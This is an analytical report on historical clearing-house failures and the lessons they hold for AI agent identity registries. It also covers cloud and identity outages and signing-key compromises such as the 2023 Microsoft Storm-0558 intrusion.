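The Caisse raised its initial margin from 140 to 800 francs a tonne during the boom. This kept the margin at about 10% of the price, which was not obviously too low, since the London sugar market required 2%. But every broker paid the same rate per tonne, however large its position. The Caisse had the power to charge Nataf more, and according to a confidential Bank of France report, it never used that power on anyone. By then, American exchanges had capped the size of positions for decades.

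Sugar prices began to fall on November 21. The exchange limited daily falls to 300 francs, and the price hit that limit seven times by December 2. On those days hardly anyone would buy, so clients who wanted to sell could not. Some stopped paying margin after placing a sell order, although it had not been executed. Others had never understood that their broker could ask them for more money.

Nataf's account at the Caisse fell into deficit on November 25, which put Nataf in default under the rules. The Caisse declared the default on December 2, after the shortfall had used up all of Nataf's initial margin. Between those dates, the Caisse kept registering Nataf's trades, against its own rulebook. Nataf was reducing its position overall, but 130 of the 271 orders it executed were purchases.

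The first day or two of delay are easy to excuse because the shortfall was 2 million francs against 74 million of initial margin, a postal strike was holding up payments, and Nataf had quickly covered earlier shortfalls. Declaring a default sooner might also have saved less than it seems, since there were few buyers. But the price did not hit its limit on November 27, and Bignon and Vuillemey argue that the Caisse could have sold part of the position that day or hedged some of it in London and New York.

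By December 2 sugar had fallen 21%, to 6,217 francs. Another fall by the daily limit would have pushed two more brokers into default, and a longer slide threatened eight to ten. On December 3 the Minister of Commerce closed the market at the Caisse's request. The closure gave the Caisse a chance to use Article 22 of the market's rules, which covered interruptions caused by exceptional events such as war. The article settled all contracts at the average price of the previous 20 trading days, about 7,400 francs. At that price Nataf would have been solvent and the Caisse would have lost nothing, at the expense of the sugar producers and dealers on the other side.

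The sellers disputed that a fall in prices was an exceptional event, and they offered to take over Nataf's position at 6,217 francs. Accepting would have let the market reopen and cost the Caisse 8.1 million francs of its 31.8 million in equity, but it refused. The sellers then offered 5,700 francs and left the offer open while the world price fell far below that, but the Caisse never accepted.

A Paris court upheld the closure that December. In June 1975 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled the closure unlawful. Article 22 therefore could not apply, and the Caisse did not have enough equity to cover its losses. The government appointed an administrator. In the settlement that followed, the sellers gave up much of what they had won, associations of sugar and beet producers added 15 million francs, and the large shareholders sold their shares for one franc each.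 Trading resumed in January 1976 through a new clearing house.

### Kuala Lumpur, 1983 or 1984

Published accounts disagree about when the Malaysian clearing house failed and which way prices were moving. BIS and *Central counterparties in evolving capital markets* (Tucker, 2013) both date the failure to 1983. Tucker, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, blamed a crash in palm oil futures. The Reserve Bank of Australia dates the failure to March 1984 and says defaults came while the price was still rising.

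The later date is almost certainly right. Lim (1984) treats the crisis as current in *UMNO Youth action tantamount to declaration of no confidence*, a speech to the Malaysian parliament on March 27, 1984. A minister had set up a tribunal to investigate it the week before, and Lim expected a default early the next month on shipments of about 80,000 tonnes of palm oil. As leader of the opposition, Lim had reason to exaggerate how bad the scandal was, but no reason to change its date by a year.

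According to the Reserve Bank, the price of palm oil rose 275% between July 1983 and mid-January 1984. That January, the trader Loo Cheng Ghee began selling futures through the broker Sakapp Commodities. A trader who sells futures without owning the goods has a "short" position and loses money if the price rises. On February 22 the clearing house asked Sakapp to restrict its trading, so Loo spread trades across five other brokers.

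Many of the contracts came due in March. Loo had no palm oil to deliver and had to buy contracts back, which drove the price up further. The exchange imposed emergency limits on March 12, and over the next two days all six brokers defaulted. Trading stopped for a week, and when it resumed the price had fallen by more than half. If that sequence is right, the crash Tucker describes came after the defaults, so it did not cause them.

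The clearing house had asked one broker to restrict its trading, but the danger came from that broker's client. All six brokers cleared through it, so it could have added up Loo's trades if it knew which were his. It also had no pooled default fund. Some people had raised concerns about manipulation in January and February, but board members reportedly held their own palm oil positions and felt too conflicted to act. A government inquiry later found that the main regulator had no powers and that its leaders thought the market regulated itself.

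The market stayed open, but a year later trading volume was more than 95% below its level before the suspension.

### Hong Kong, 1987

The Hong Kong Futures Exchange started trading futures on the Hang Seng share index in May 1986, and by September 1987 the number of contracts traded each month had grown about twentyfold. The exchange ran the market, a separate clearing house set margins, and a third company, the Futures Guarantee Corporation, guaranteed the trades. According to the Davison Report, the official inquiry, the guarantor had HK$15 million of capital and about HK$7.5 million of reserves (extracts in Securities and Futures Commission, 1988).

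Robert Ng and a few associates held more than half of all long positions. The sellers were mainly arbitrageurs, firms that had bought shares and sold futures to profit from a gap between the two prices.

On October 19, 1987, the index fell 11%, while initial margin covered a fall of about 8%. Members paid nearly all of an emergency margin call that day, but not all of the much larger call based on closing prices. Of the HK$382 million due, HK$108 million was still unpaid at the end of the day, almost five times what the guarantor had. Wall Street fell 22.6% that night, and in the morning the stock exchange closed for the rest of the week, followed by the futures exchange.

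The chairman of the futures exchange wanted to end all contracts at the October 19 closing price. Like Article 22 in Paris, this would have protected the guarantor at the expense of traders who had sold futures. The government resisted because arbitrageurs held shares worth HK$5 billion to HK$6 billion against their futures, and cancelling the futures would have forced them to sell the shares into a collapsing market.

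The government first turned down a similar plan from the brokers, then arranged a HK$2 billion loan to the guarantor over the weekend. Half came from a public fund, a quarter from the guarantor's shareholders and a quarter from brokers and exchange members. The arbitrageurs promised not to sell their shares unless they closed the matching futures, and they kept the promise.

The brokers had calculated that HK$2 billion would cover a 1,000-point fall in the index. When the markets reopened on October 26, the index fell 1,120 points in a day, and 45 members of the futures exchange defaulted. The government and three banks arranged a second HK$2 billion overnight, but nobody had to draw on it. Some members paid late and the clearing house sold other positions, so the guarantor ended up borrowing HK$1.795 billion, about 80 times its own resources.

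The futures market survived. Cox, in *Central counterparties in crisis*, calls this the only known successful resolution of a CCP, meaning a rescue led by a public authority that kept the service running. According to *Current status of the "Life Boat Loan"*, a note to Hong Kong's Provisional Legislative Council, the money to repay the loan came from the defaulters and a special levy on both exchanges. People who traded ordinary shares therefore helped pay for the futures guarantor's failure.

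The Davison Report concluded that splitting the work between three companies had made it unclear who was responsible for what, and that any of them should have acted to limit the largest positions. It described the supervisors as passive and noted that the government had often delayed or rejected the commissioner's requests for more resources.

### Why a weak CCP may prefer to wait

Bignon and Vuillemey attribute the Caisse's conduct to who would bear the losses. A CCP's owners can lose no more than they have invested. If a large member misses a payment, closing out its position is certain to cost the owners money, while waiting might cost them nothing. If waiting goes badly, other people bear part of the loss. On VoxEU, Bignon and Vuillemey call the decision to wait a "gamble for resurrection".

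Suppose a CCP has equity of 30 and no default fund. Closing out a failed member today would cost 20. If the CCP waits, there is a 40% chance that prices recover and the loss disappears, and a 60% chance that it grows to 90.

| Choice | Cost to owners | Cost to everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close out now | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Wait, and prices recover (40%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, and prices keep moving (60%) | 30 | 60 | 90 |
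| Wait, on average | 18 | 36 | 54 |

Waiting costs the owners 18 on average, so they prefer it to a certain loss of 20. But it costs the whole system 54, nearly three times as much as acting now.

The result depends on the CCP being thinly capitalised. With equity of 50, waiting would cost the owners 0.6 × 50 = 30 on average, so they would rather close out. In this example, the owners switch from waiting to closing out when equity reaches about 33. Future profits have the same effect as equity, because a CCP that fails can no longer earn fees. If the owners of the original CCP also expected to lose future profits worth 10, waiting would cost them 0.6 × 40 = 24, and they would close out.

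The Paris figures fit the argument better for the sellers' second offer than for their first. When the first offer came, the Caisse could accept a certain loss of 8.1 million francs or go to court and risk losing 31.8 million. Refusing made sense for shareholders only if they thought they had at least a 75% chance of winning, or a higher chance if they valued the Caisse's future business. That estimate was optimistic, since the Council of State had struck down a similar decision about the cereals market in the 1930s. The Caisse's equity was worthless at any price below 5,900 francs, so when the second offer came, at 5,700, its shareholders had nothing left to lose by refusing.

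The people in charge may also have been protecting their own firms. The brokerage firm of the Caisse's president held a small long position in sugar. The president of the brokers' association, which also pressed for the closure, ran the firm with the largest long position after Nataf's. A high settlement price would have helped both firms. Bignon and Vuillemey treat these conflicts of interest as a weakness in governance that made the gamble more likely, but they could explain much of the Caisse's behaviour even without the effect of limited liability.

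Shareholders do not seem to have wanted weak controls before the crisis, and the temptation to gamble appeared only once a large loss was close. When the Caisse raised initial margins in 1974, its share price rose over the following days by an average of 2.3% more than the wider market would predict, though this estimate rests on only eight increases. The rise suggests that investors knew the Caisse could fail and welcomed more caution, even if it reduced trading fees.

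A modern default waterfall, in which surviving members share the losses, may not remove the temptation to wait. Suppose that the CCP in the example puts up 5 of its own money and that its members' fund can absorb the rest. Closing out now costs the owners 5, while waiting costs them 0.6 × 5 = 3 on average. They still gain by waiting, even if the chance of a recovery is tiny. But they have less at stake, and the members whose money is used next have a strong reason to demand quick action. Bignon and Vuillemey therefore favour strict rules over managers' discretion once a member is in trouble, and more say for members who need the clearing service to continue.

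Rules help only if an outsider can tell whether the CCP is following them. In the published version of the study, Bignon and Vuillemey (2020) stress that a failing institution may misreport to its supervisor to shift losses away from its owners. They argue that the minister who had the power to close the Paris market did not know the rulebook well enough to see that the Caisse's reading of Article 22 was doubtful.

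### Have modern rules fixed the causes?

The Reserve Bank of Australia finds three causes of the failures besides the swings in price. A single trader or broker had a position large enough to endanger the clearing house. The people who should have acted had reasons not to. Supervisors were weak, absent or badly informed. Price swings alone were not enough to cause a failure, since clearing houses in London and New York survived the same collapse in sugar prices. Their customers were mostly diversified financial institutions, which could meet margin calls that ruined small investors in Paris.

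The Reserve Bank judges that modern rules have largely dealt with these causes. CCPs now charge extra margin on concentrated positions, hold default funds, put some of their own capital at risk and answer to supervisors with real powers. The Bank is less confident about the monitoring of clients, which CCPs often leave to their members. A trader who split a position between six brokers, as Loo did, might still be hard to spot.

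A loss in Sweden in 2018 tested several of these protections. Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, had bet through Nasdaq Clearing that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. The gap widened instead, and on September 10 he failed to pay a margin call in full. Selling his position produced a loss of €114 million beyond his collateral, according to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018). The first layer of Nasdaq Clearing's own capital covered €7 million. The other €107 million came from members who had not defaulted, and used up almost two-thirds of their €166 million fund.

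Nasdaq Clearing had halved the margin on the position because it assumed that the two electricity prices would keep moving together. It required no extra margin for the position's size, although Aas held a large part of a shrinking market. BIS contrasts this with the interest rate swaps that Lehman Brothers had cleared in London. That portfolio had a face value of $9 trillion, and closing it used about a third of Lehman's margin. The portfolio was fairly balanced and belonged to a much bigger market, so the CCP could reduce its risk and auction it off over several weeks.

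Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, set out further faults in *Warning and administrative fine* (2021). Aas was the only private individual among the commodity members. Nasdaq Clearing set each member's minimum capital by type of membership, not by the size of the member's bets, and checked it once a year. Two days after the missed payment, it announced that it had closed out the portfolio, but it had actually bought contracts that roughly offset the portfolio, and it held both for another ten months. Nasdaq Clearing replied that the hedge was perfect and that "close out" referred to its own procedures. The supervisor rejected both arguments.

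Nasdaq Clearing appealed, saying it disagreed with several of the basic assessments behind the decision (Buli, 2021, Reuters). A court cut the fine from 300 million to 250 million kronor in 2022, and the highest administrative court declined to hear the case the next year, according to Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*.

The Swedish case supports the Reserve Bank on default funds but weakens its judgement on regulation. Nasdaq Clearing's default fund worked, and the CCP stayed open after a loss that would have destroyed any of the three older ones, none of which had such a fund. But European law already required CCPs to check that members could bear their risks, and Nasdaq Clearing did not do this properly. The supervisor established most of the faults only after the default.

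These three cases show that a CCP can fail in these ways, and the Paris archives show in detail how one did, but three failures are too few to estimate how often CCPs fail or how much each cause matters. Everyone who has studied them started from clearing houses that collapsed, and nobody seems to have counted those that had a dominant member, a conflicted board or a weak supervisor and came through unharmed. All three served fairly small markets in which individual speculators held much of the risk, whereas the main members of the largest CCPs today are big banks. Losses can also arise in other ways. In 2013 a small Korean broker made a trading error in calm markets that cost the other members of its clearing house more than $40 million, according to BIS.

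### The same causes in a trust service

As before, the parallels between clearing houses and trust services are inferences.

A registry's equivalent of Nataf would be a developer whose agents make up more than half of those listed. Suppose the registry finds that this developer has been careless and that thieves have hijacked some of its agents. Removing the developer would stop most agent purchases at every merchant that relies on the registry, so the operator would be tempted to give it more time than a small developer, whose removal would inconvenience only a few customers. Browser makers have faced a similar problem with large certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites. A registry could limit the danger by monitoring each developer's share and setting stricter requirements for the largest, as CCPs now do with concentrated positions.

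Loo's tactic would be easier to copy with AI agents. A fraudster banned by one developer could enrol agents through five others, and each would see only a small, ordinary-looking customer. A registry that linked every agent to a verified person or company could count the fraudster's agents together, but one that recorded only the developers would miss the connection, as the Kuala Lumpur clearing house did.

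The incentive to delay could be stronger for a trust service than for a CCP. Suppose an operator suspects that someone has copied its signing key. Announcing the theft and replacing every credential would cost it 20. If it keeps quiet, there is a 40% chance that the thief never uses the key and a 60% chance of frauds costing 90. If the operator's terms of use cap its liability at 30, it faces the same choice as the CCP, since keeping quiet would cost it an expected 18 instead of 20. Because the cap comes from a contract rather than a shortage of capital, even a very rich operator would face this temptation.

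Fear of losing customers discourages operators from hiding a theft, and for many that may be enough. This fear is weakest for a dominant service, because merchants angry about a hidden theft may have nowhere else to go. An operator that earns a fee on every purchase an agent makes also has a reason to keep doubtful agents listed, much as the board members in Kuala Lumpur had positions of their own to think about.

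An operator could make an announcement like Nasdaq Clearing's by declaring a breach contained while forged credentials are still in use. Merchants could not easily check such a claim. A public log like the Agent Name Service's would help only if merchants checked that a credential was listed there before accepting it.

Agent registries have less supervision than CCPs had in 2018, and the division of work resembles Hong Kong's. In the headset purchase, Experian checks the shopper, Visa or Mastercard admits the agent, and Cloudflare verifies the signature. Each could do its own job correctly while assuming that one of the others would notice a hijacked agent. Hong Kong's exchange, clearing house and guarantor had supervisors with a duty to watch all three, even if they did it badly, but no authority appears to have that duty for the agent services.

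## Outages of an identity service

A single faulty file can stop a trust service, even without any of the misjudgements that ruined the three clearing houses. Some effects are immediate, while others build up over hours.

Enrolment and the issuing of new credentials stop immediately, so an agent that needs a fresh token for a purchase can't get one. Existing credentials keep working until they expire, as long as relying parties can check them against a stored key. A ten-minute outage may therefore pass almost unnoticed, while a ten-hour one could stop most agents. Relying parties also stop receiving news of revocations. If a thief hijacks an agent during the outage, its owner may be unable to report the theft, and merchants have no way to learn of it.

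### Fail open or fail closed

A merchant that cannot complete a check must choose between admitting agents unchecked (failing open), which risks fraud, and rejecting them (failing closed), which loses honest customers. A shop that earns $10 on an honest order and loses $90 of goods on a fraudulent one profits from admitting unchecked agents as long as fewer than 10% of their orders are fraudulent. With 1,000 orders an hour and 1% fraud, failing open earns 990 × $10 − 10 × $90 = $9,000 an hour, while failing closed earns nothing.

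But the fraudsters' 1% share comes from a time when the checks were working. If fraudsters notice that the checks are down and their share rises to 20%, the shop loses $10,000 an hour. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to cause an outage, because knocking out the trust service removes the check at every merchant that fails open.

If answering an honest request saves a clinic $10 of staff time and releasing a record to an impostor costs it $10,000, the clinic should fail closed once about one request in 1,000 is fraudulent. Shops that sell cheap goods will probably tend to fail open, and banks and hospitals to fail closed. Refusing a request can also be dangerous, for instance when the agent is reordering a patient's insulin.

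*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites an estimate from New Relic, a monitoring company, that a high-impact outage costs an average of $1.85 million an hour. A shop that loses only its agent customers would lose far less while agents make few purchases, so failing closed costs less now than it may later.

A relying party, such as a merchant, that leaves verification to a content delivery network may also be letting the network decide whether to admit agents during an outage, perhaps without knowing the default. Merchants that decide for themselves have options between admitting all agents and refusing them all, such as admitting familiar agents up to a spending cap and asking the shopper to confirm anything larger.

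### Average downtime and simultaneous downtime

A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 9 hours a year. An agent's purchase may need several such services at once, such as the shop's site, the content delivery network, the reputation service, the card network and the shopper's bank. If each of these five fails independently 0.1% of the time, they all work 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%, of the time, and agents can't buy for about 44 hours a year. If all five always failed at the same moments, agents would be unable to buy for only about 9 hours a year.

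Suppose ten shops each run their own check, and each check is down 0.1% of the time. The chance that all ten are down together is 0.001¹⁰, which is effectively zero. If they instead share one service with the same downtime, all ten checks are down together 0.1% of the time.

| | Ten separate checks | One shared check |
|---|---|---|
| Average downtime per shop | 9 hours a year | 9 hours a year |
| At least one shop down | 87 hours a year | 9 hours a year |
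| Two or more down together | Less than half an hour a year | 9 hours a year |
| All ten down together | Effectively never | 9 hours a year |

When shops check agents' identities separately, an agent that one shop can't admit can nearly always buy from another. Centralizing the checks leaves the average shop no worse off, but it removes these alternatives, because no shop can check the agent while the shared service is down.

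The average stays the same only if the shared service is exactly as reliable as the separate ones, and a specialist operator may well be more reliable than a small shop. At 99.99% availability, the shared service would be down for 53 minutes a year. Many shops would accept losing their checks at the same time for those minutes if they gained eight more hours of working checks a year. The calculation for separate checks also depends on their failing independently, and services that run on the same cloud often don't.

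### Outages that stopped logins

On the night of October 19, 2025, a fault in Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, cut off its DynamoDB database in Northern Virginia. One copy of a program that updates the database's internet addresses was running late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old set as out of date, leaving the database with no address, so nothing could connect to it. The disruption lasted 14 and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

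AWS's identity services depended on DynamoDB, a database service. Customers' staff had trouble signing in for about an hour and a half. The Security Token Service, which gives software temporary credentials, produced errors for 88 minutes that night and another 88 the next morning. Some failures spread beyond Virginia. Because of a defect, the Redshift data warehouse sent requests to the Virginia identity service from every region, so customers everywhere were unable to run queries using logins from that service.

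Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but much of the system stayed down. AWS tracks its physical servers through leases, which a management program must keep renewing. Many leases had expired during the outage, and the program tried to re-establish them all at once. The queue was so long that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming work and restarted some machines, and every lease was in place again three hours after the database came back.

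Expired credentials caused the longest delay. Some Redshift machines could not refresh their credentials, so automated software tried to replace the machines, but AWS could not start new ones at the time. AWS restored the last of the affected Redshift machines more than 28 hours after the original fault. Rented servers that were running before the outage kept working throughout.

Cloudflare's failure on November 18, 2025 began in the system that scores visitors as human or automated, which makes it a closer parallel to an agent reputation service. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare sends to its whole network every few minutes. The larger file exceeded a built-in limit and crashed the software that routes traffic. Core traffic failed for about three hours, and full recovery took nearly six hours (Prince, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, 2025).

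Cloudflare Access, which companies use to control who can open their internal software, failed closed. People who had already logged in could continue, but most others saw an error page. An older version of the routing software stayed up but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots turned away many genuine visitors. Site owners would have struggled to turn off the faulty bot scoring, because most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard. Its login page used a Cloudflare test for human visitors that was also down. After the fix, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard for another 50 minutes.

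Several identity providers went down with Cloudflare that day. Logto's *Service partially unavailable* lists affected login services in Europe, the US, Australia and Japan, and Nevis' *[Incident] Cloudflare outage* (2025) records a full outage of its authentication service. Auth0's *Errors with Edge Provider* (2025) covers ten production environments, though Auth0 did not name the provider. A company using two of these firms, one as a backup for the other, might have lost both. That June, storage that Cloudflare itself used for authentication had also failed for almost two and a half hours, and part of that storage ran on another company's cloud, according to Cloudflare (2025).

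Microsoft had a longer outage on November 12, 2026, lasting almost 24 hours, but 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* mainly describes a loss of access to mailboxes. None of the ten headings in Haranas's list of the year's biggest cloud outages names an identity service. These cases suggest that a trust service is more likely to fail because the infrastructure beneath it fails than because its own checks are faulty, though a handful of famous outages is too small a sample to establish a rate.

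A login problem caused an outage on September 16, 2026 at Salesforce, which sells business software. Requests stalled while waiting for an internal login service and used up the servers' capacity. The outage affected hundreds of separate installations in countries including the US, Germany and Japan, and engineers took about three hours to find and test a fix, according to International Business Times' *Salesforce Suffers Global Outage on Day Two of Dreamforce* (2026).

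A slow login service can do more damage than one that is clearly down. Suppose a server can work on 100 requests at a time. It handles 1,000 requests a second if each takes a tenth of a second, but only about three a second if each waits 30 seconds for the login service to respond. Visitors who don't need to log in then have to wait too. Merchants can limit the delays by giving up on a login check after about a second, but they then have to decide whether to admit the unverified agent.

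A service designed to fail open when an identity check is unavailable may still lock users out if the check returns wrong data. AWS had designed its customer support site to skip an account-checking system that failed to respond. During the October outage, that system returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

### What changes with agents

Security teams like short-lived credentials for agents because a stolen one soon stops working, but legitimate agents must keep returning to the operator for new ones. The table assumes that agents renew their credentials only when they expire, that expiry times are evenly spread, and that nobody can get a new credential during the outage. The shorter outage in the table is as long as the first disruption of AWS's token service.

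| Credential lifetime | Agents locked out after 88 minutes | Agents locked out after 24 hours | Longest use of a stolen credential without revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | All | All | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 6% | All | 24 hours |
| 7 days | 1% | 14% | 7 days |

Renewing credentials early greatly reduces lockouts during an outage and adds little work. If agents renew 24-hour credentials after 12 hours, every agent has at least 12 hours left when an outage starts, so an 88-minute outage locks none of them out. The operator has to issue twice as many credentials. Early renewal helps little with one-hour credentials, which would all still expire during an outage of that length.

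Agents can also delay recovery by retrying at machine speed. Suppose a token service handles 1,000 requests a second, 60,000 agents are waiting when it returns, and each agent abandons its request after 10 seconds and sends a new one. The service answers the first 10,000 in time. The other 50,000 agents then send new requests, but these time out too because the abandoned requests ahead of them take 50 seconds to clear. The service then works at full capacity but finishes nothing in time, much as AWS's management program did with its leases.

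One faulty program may be enough to disrupt logins. On September 25, 2026, users could not log in to one section of Salesforce's marketing software, according to Pingoru's *We're investigating an issue impacting login access to Stack 401* (2026), a copy of the company's status notice. Pingoru's *featurePerfDegradation* (2026) records that Salesforce then identified a single integration, a program connected to its software, that was sending a high volume of login requests to that section.

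The usual fix is for each program to wait longer after every failed attempt and to vary the wait randomly, so that programs do not all retry at once. Agents could follow this rule more reliably than impatient people do. But the operator cannot make thousands of developers adopt the rule, so it also needs to cap each agent's requests and discard old requests.

People locked out of a system can phone a colleague or pay another way, but an agent working overnight may have no one to ask. It might stop, or look for a shop that doesn't check credentials, which would move business to the least careful merchants just when fraud is hardest to detect. But an agent can also wait until morning with almost no loss, or present a credential from another card network if its developer has enrolled it with both. outages.live's *Login Page Unavailable in OK6* (2026) offers AI agents a tool for looking up whether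 a provider is down. Official status pages can also fail. Cloudflare's went down during its November 2025 outage, apparently by coincidence, which led some of its engineers to suspect an attack.

### Stored copies and late revocations

A merchant with a signed copy of the registry can keep checking agents during most outages, but it learns of revocations late. If a registry lists a million agents and revokes about ten hijacked ones each day, a merchant using a day-old copy will wrongly trust about ten agents. Refusing every agent would turn away a million to stop those ten. But ten hijacked agents could do a lot of harm if the thieves knew that the list was not being updated, so it makes sense to limit the copy's age according to what is at stake, perhaps to a day for a headset purchase but to less than five minutes for a large bank transfer.

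Okta, an identity provider, makes a similar trade when it puts part of its service into read-only mode. For about two hours on December 26, 2025, some customers' users could log in and open applications, but nobody could change users or settings, according to Pingoru's *Okta incident* (2025). People could keep working, but an administrator presumably could not have disabled a hijacked agent's account.

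Copies can also spread mistakes. In February 2026 a Cloudflare clean-up program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything, and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses before engineers stopped it. Haranas puts the outage at six hours. If a registry made the same error, every merchant that refreshed its copy would drop legitimate agents. Merchants could keep the previous version and reject any update that suddenly removes a large share of the list, but they would then also reject a genuine mass revocation after the theft of a signing key.

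### Cells that fail separately

An operator can also divide its service into cells, separate copies that each serve some of its customers. If a registry had 20 equal cells and one failed, merchants would lose contact with 5% of agents instead of all of them. Okta is built this way and reports the status of each cell. On November 9, 2026, organisations in its cell OK6 had trouble signing in to Okta and to applications that rely on it. Okta's first notice, which outages.live copied, mentioned no other cell and gave no cause. A year earlier, a surge of requests caused errors in cell 14 for ten minutes. Okta found that the problem stayed within that cell, according to Pingoru.

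Dividing a service into cells does not protect it from a fault in something the cells share. On July 24, 2026, an outside company's failure disrupted logins in four Okta cells at once, including one used for testing, according to Okta's *System Status*. In December 2024, a problem in Okta's own core platform affected logins in at least three cells for 78 minutes.

Cells also need spare capacity, and operators are tempted to share it by sending traffic from a struggling cell to healthy ones. Suppose four cells each run at 60% of capacity. If one fails and the others take over its traffic, they run at 80%. If a second fails, the remaining two would need to run at 120%, so they would fail too.

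Microsoft's outage in November 2026 seems to have spread in a similar way. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a hidden Windows defect made gateway servers freeze under heavy load, and the system automatically redistributed the traffic as capacity disappeared. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) lists a failed containment system among the causes. An operator can avoid this kind of spread by forbidding its cells to take over each other's traffic, but customers of a failed cell then have to wait until engineers repair it.

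## Stolen keys and forged credentials

Fear of an outage can also make an identity service less secure. In 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing the signing keys for its consumer accounts because replacing them manually had contributed to a major cloud outage. Two years later, hackers used one of the old keys to read the email of senior US officials. Users notice an outage within minutes, but Microsoft learned of the stolen key only after a customer spotted something odd.

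### How far one key reaches

A thief with an operator's signing key can forge credentials for a made-up agent or a trusted one, raise the agent's spending limit and choose when the credentials expire. Short-lived credentials offer little protection, because the thief can sign new ones as the old ones expire. The operator can't revoke the forgeries individually, since it has no record of them. It has to withdraw the key, which also invalidates every genuine credential signed with it.

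A stolen signing key exposes every party that accepts credentials signed with it. The theft of a key that an employer uses only for its own systems exposes just those systems, but if 10,000 merchants accept a registry's credentials, the theft of its key exposes all of them at once.

The equivalent attack on the card networks' directories would presumably be to insert a false entry. Every merchant that relied on the directory would then accept the intruder's agent. The operator would be more likely to find a false entry than a forged credential, because its staff could compare the directory with their enrolment records.

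A bug in the software that checks signatures can do similar damage even if no key is stolen. Suppose 10,000 shops rely on one content delivery network to check signatures, and a bug makes it accept credentials signed with the wrong key. An impostor could then get into all 10,000 shops, however well the registry guarded its own key.

In both cases the intrusion looks like normal use, because the shop's records show a known agent with a valid signature. Only the agent's behaviour might reveal the intruder, and only to someone who knows how the real agent usually behaves.

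### Microsoft's 2016 key

The most detailed public account of a signing-key theft is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of officials and private-sector experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the government.

In 2016, Microsoft created a key to sign logins for consumer accounts, and planned to retire it in March 2021. Its separate identity system for organisations already replaced keys automatically, but the consumer system, which was more than 20 years old, relied on staff to replace them. When Microsoft stopped this manual process, the 2016 key stayed valid, and there was no alarm to alert staff to the key's age.

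A consumer key should not have given access to an organisation's mail. But customers had asked for a single place to look up both systems' public keys, and Microsoft provided one without adequately updating its credential-checking software to distinguish between the two kinds. Its hosted email service, Exchange Online, therefore accepted the consumer key's signature on logins to organisations' mailboxes. According to the Board, the two mistakes together gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

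Microsoft calls the intruders Storm-0558, and investigators link them to the Chinese state. The Chinese embassy denied involvement, according to The Record's *DHS blames ‘cascade of security failures at Microsoft’ for China hack* (2024). In May and June 2023, the group broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

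The group used only a tiny part of the access the key gave it. Microsoft believes the group chose few targets to lower the risk of detection. The key could also have given it access to other Microsoft applications and to some run by outside companies that relied on Microsoft's identity provider. Unlike a spy, a fraudster with an agent registry's key might defraud as many shops as possible before the operator revoked the key.

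State Department staff were the first to notice the intrusion. They had paid for a premium licence that included logs of each mailbox access, and had written a rule that flagged access by unusual programs. The rule had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated when it produced alerts in mid-June. Microsoft initially assumed that someone had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices, and took ten days to discover that the logins were forged. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' devices, because Microsoft's early advice had suggested that the devices were compromised.

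The key's age helped the investigators. Microsoft no longer signed anything with it, so any new login that used it had to be a forgery, and the company could search for those logins. If the thieves had stolen a key in daily use, Microsoft would have had to separate their logins from a vast number of genuine ones.

How the group got the key is still unknown. Microsoft considered 46 explanations, from a corrupt insider to a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. For six months, customers had reason to think Microsoft had found and fixed the leak. Storm-0558 had also broken into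 Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through an engineer's account, but no direct evidence connects that intrusion to the key.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. A Microsoft spokesperson told The Record that recent events had shown the company needed a new culture of engineering security in its own networks.

### A missing check in Entra ID

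Two years later, in July 2025, the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a fault with a similar reach that involved no stolen key. It was in Entra ID, Microsoft's directory and login service for organisations, and it let him get from one customer's separate section of the service, called a tenant, into another's.

*One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) explains that Microsoft's services used internal credentials called Actor tokens to act for users when communicating with each other. An older interface to the directory accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. Someone with a token from their own tenant could therefore impersonate any user in another tenant, including its most powerful administrators.

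An intruder could have reached nearly every Entra ID customer. The likely exceptions were customers on the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, which have their own signing keys. The intruder could have read staff details, security settings and recovery keys for encrypted laptops. By posing as an administrator, they could also have created accounts and accessed the organisation's email, files and rented servers. Microsoft's accounts for AI agents are in the same directory, so the intruder could presumably have changed those too.

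An intruder who only read the directory would have left no trace that the victim could see, because Microsoft did not log the issuing of Actor tokens and the old interface did not record reads. Changes usually left an entry, but it would have looked like a real administrator's work to anyone who didn't know the telltale signs. The tokens also bypassed the access rules that customers had set, and nobody could revoke them during the 24 hours they were valid. Mollema argues that Actor tokens should never have existed and that the design "lacks almost every security control that you would want".

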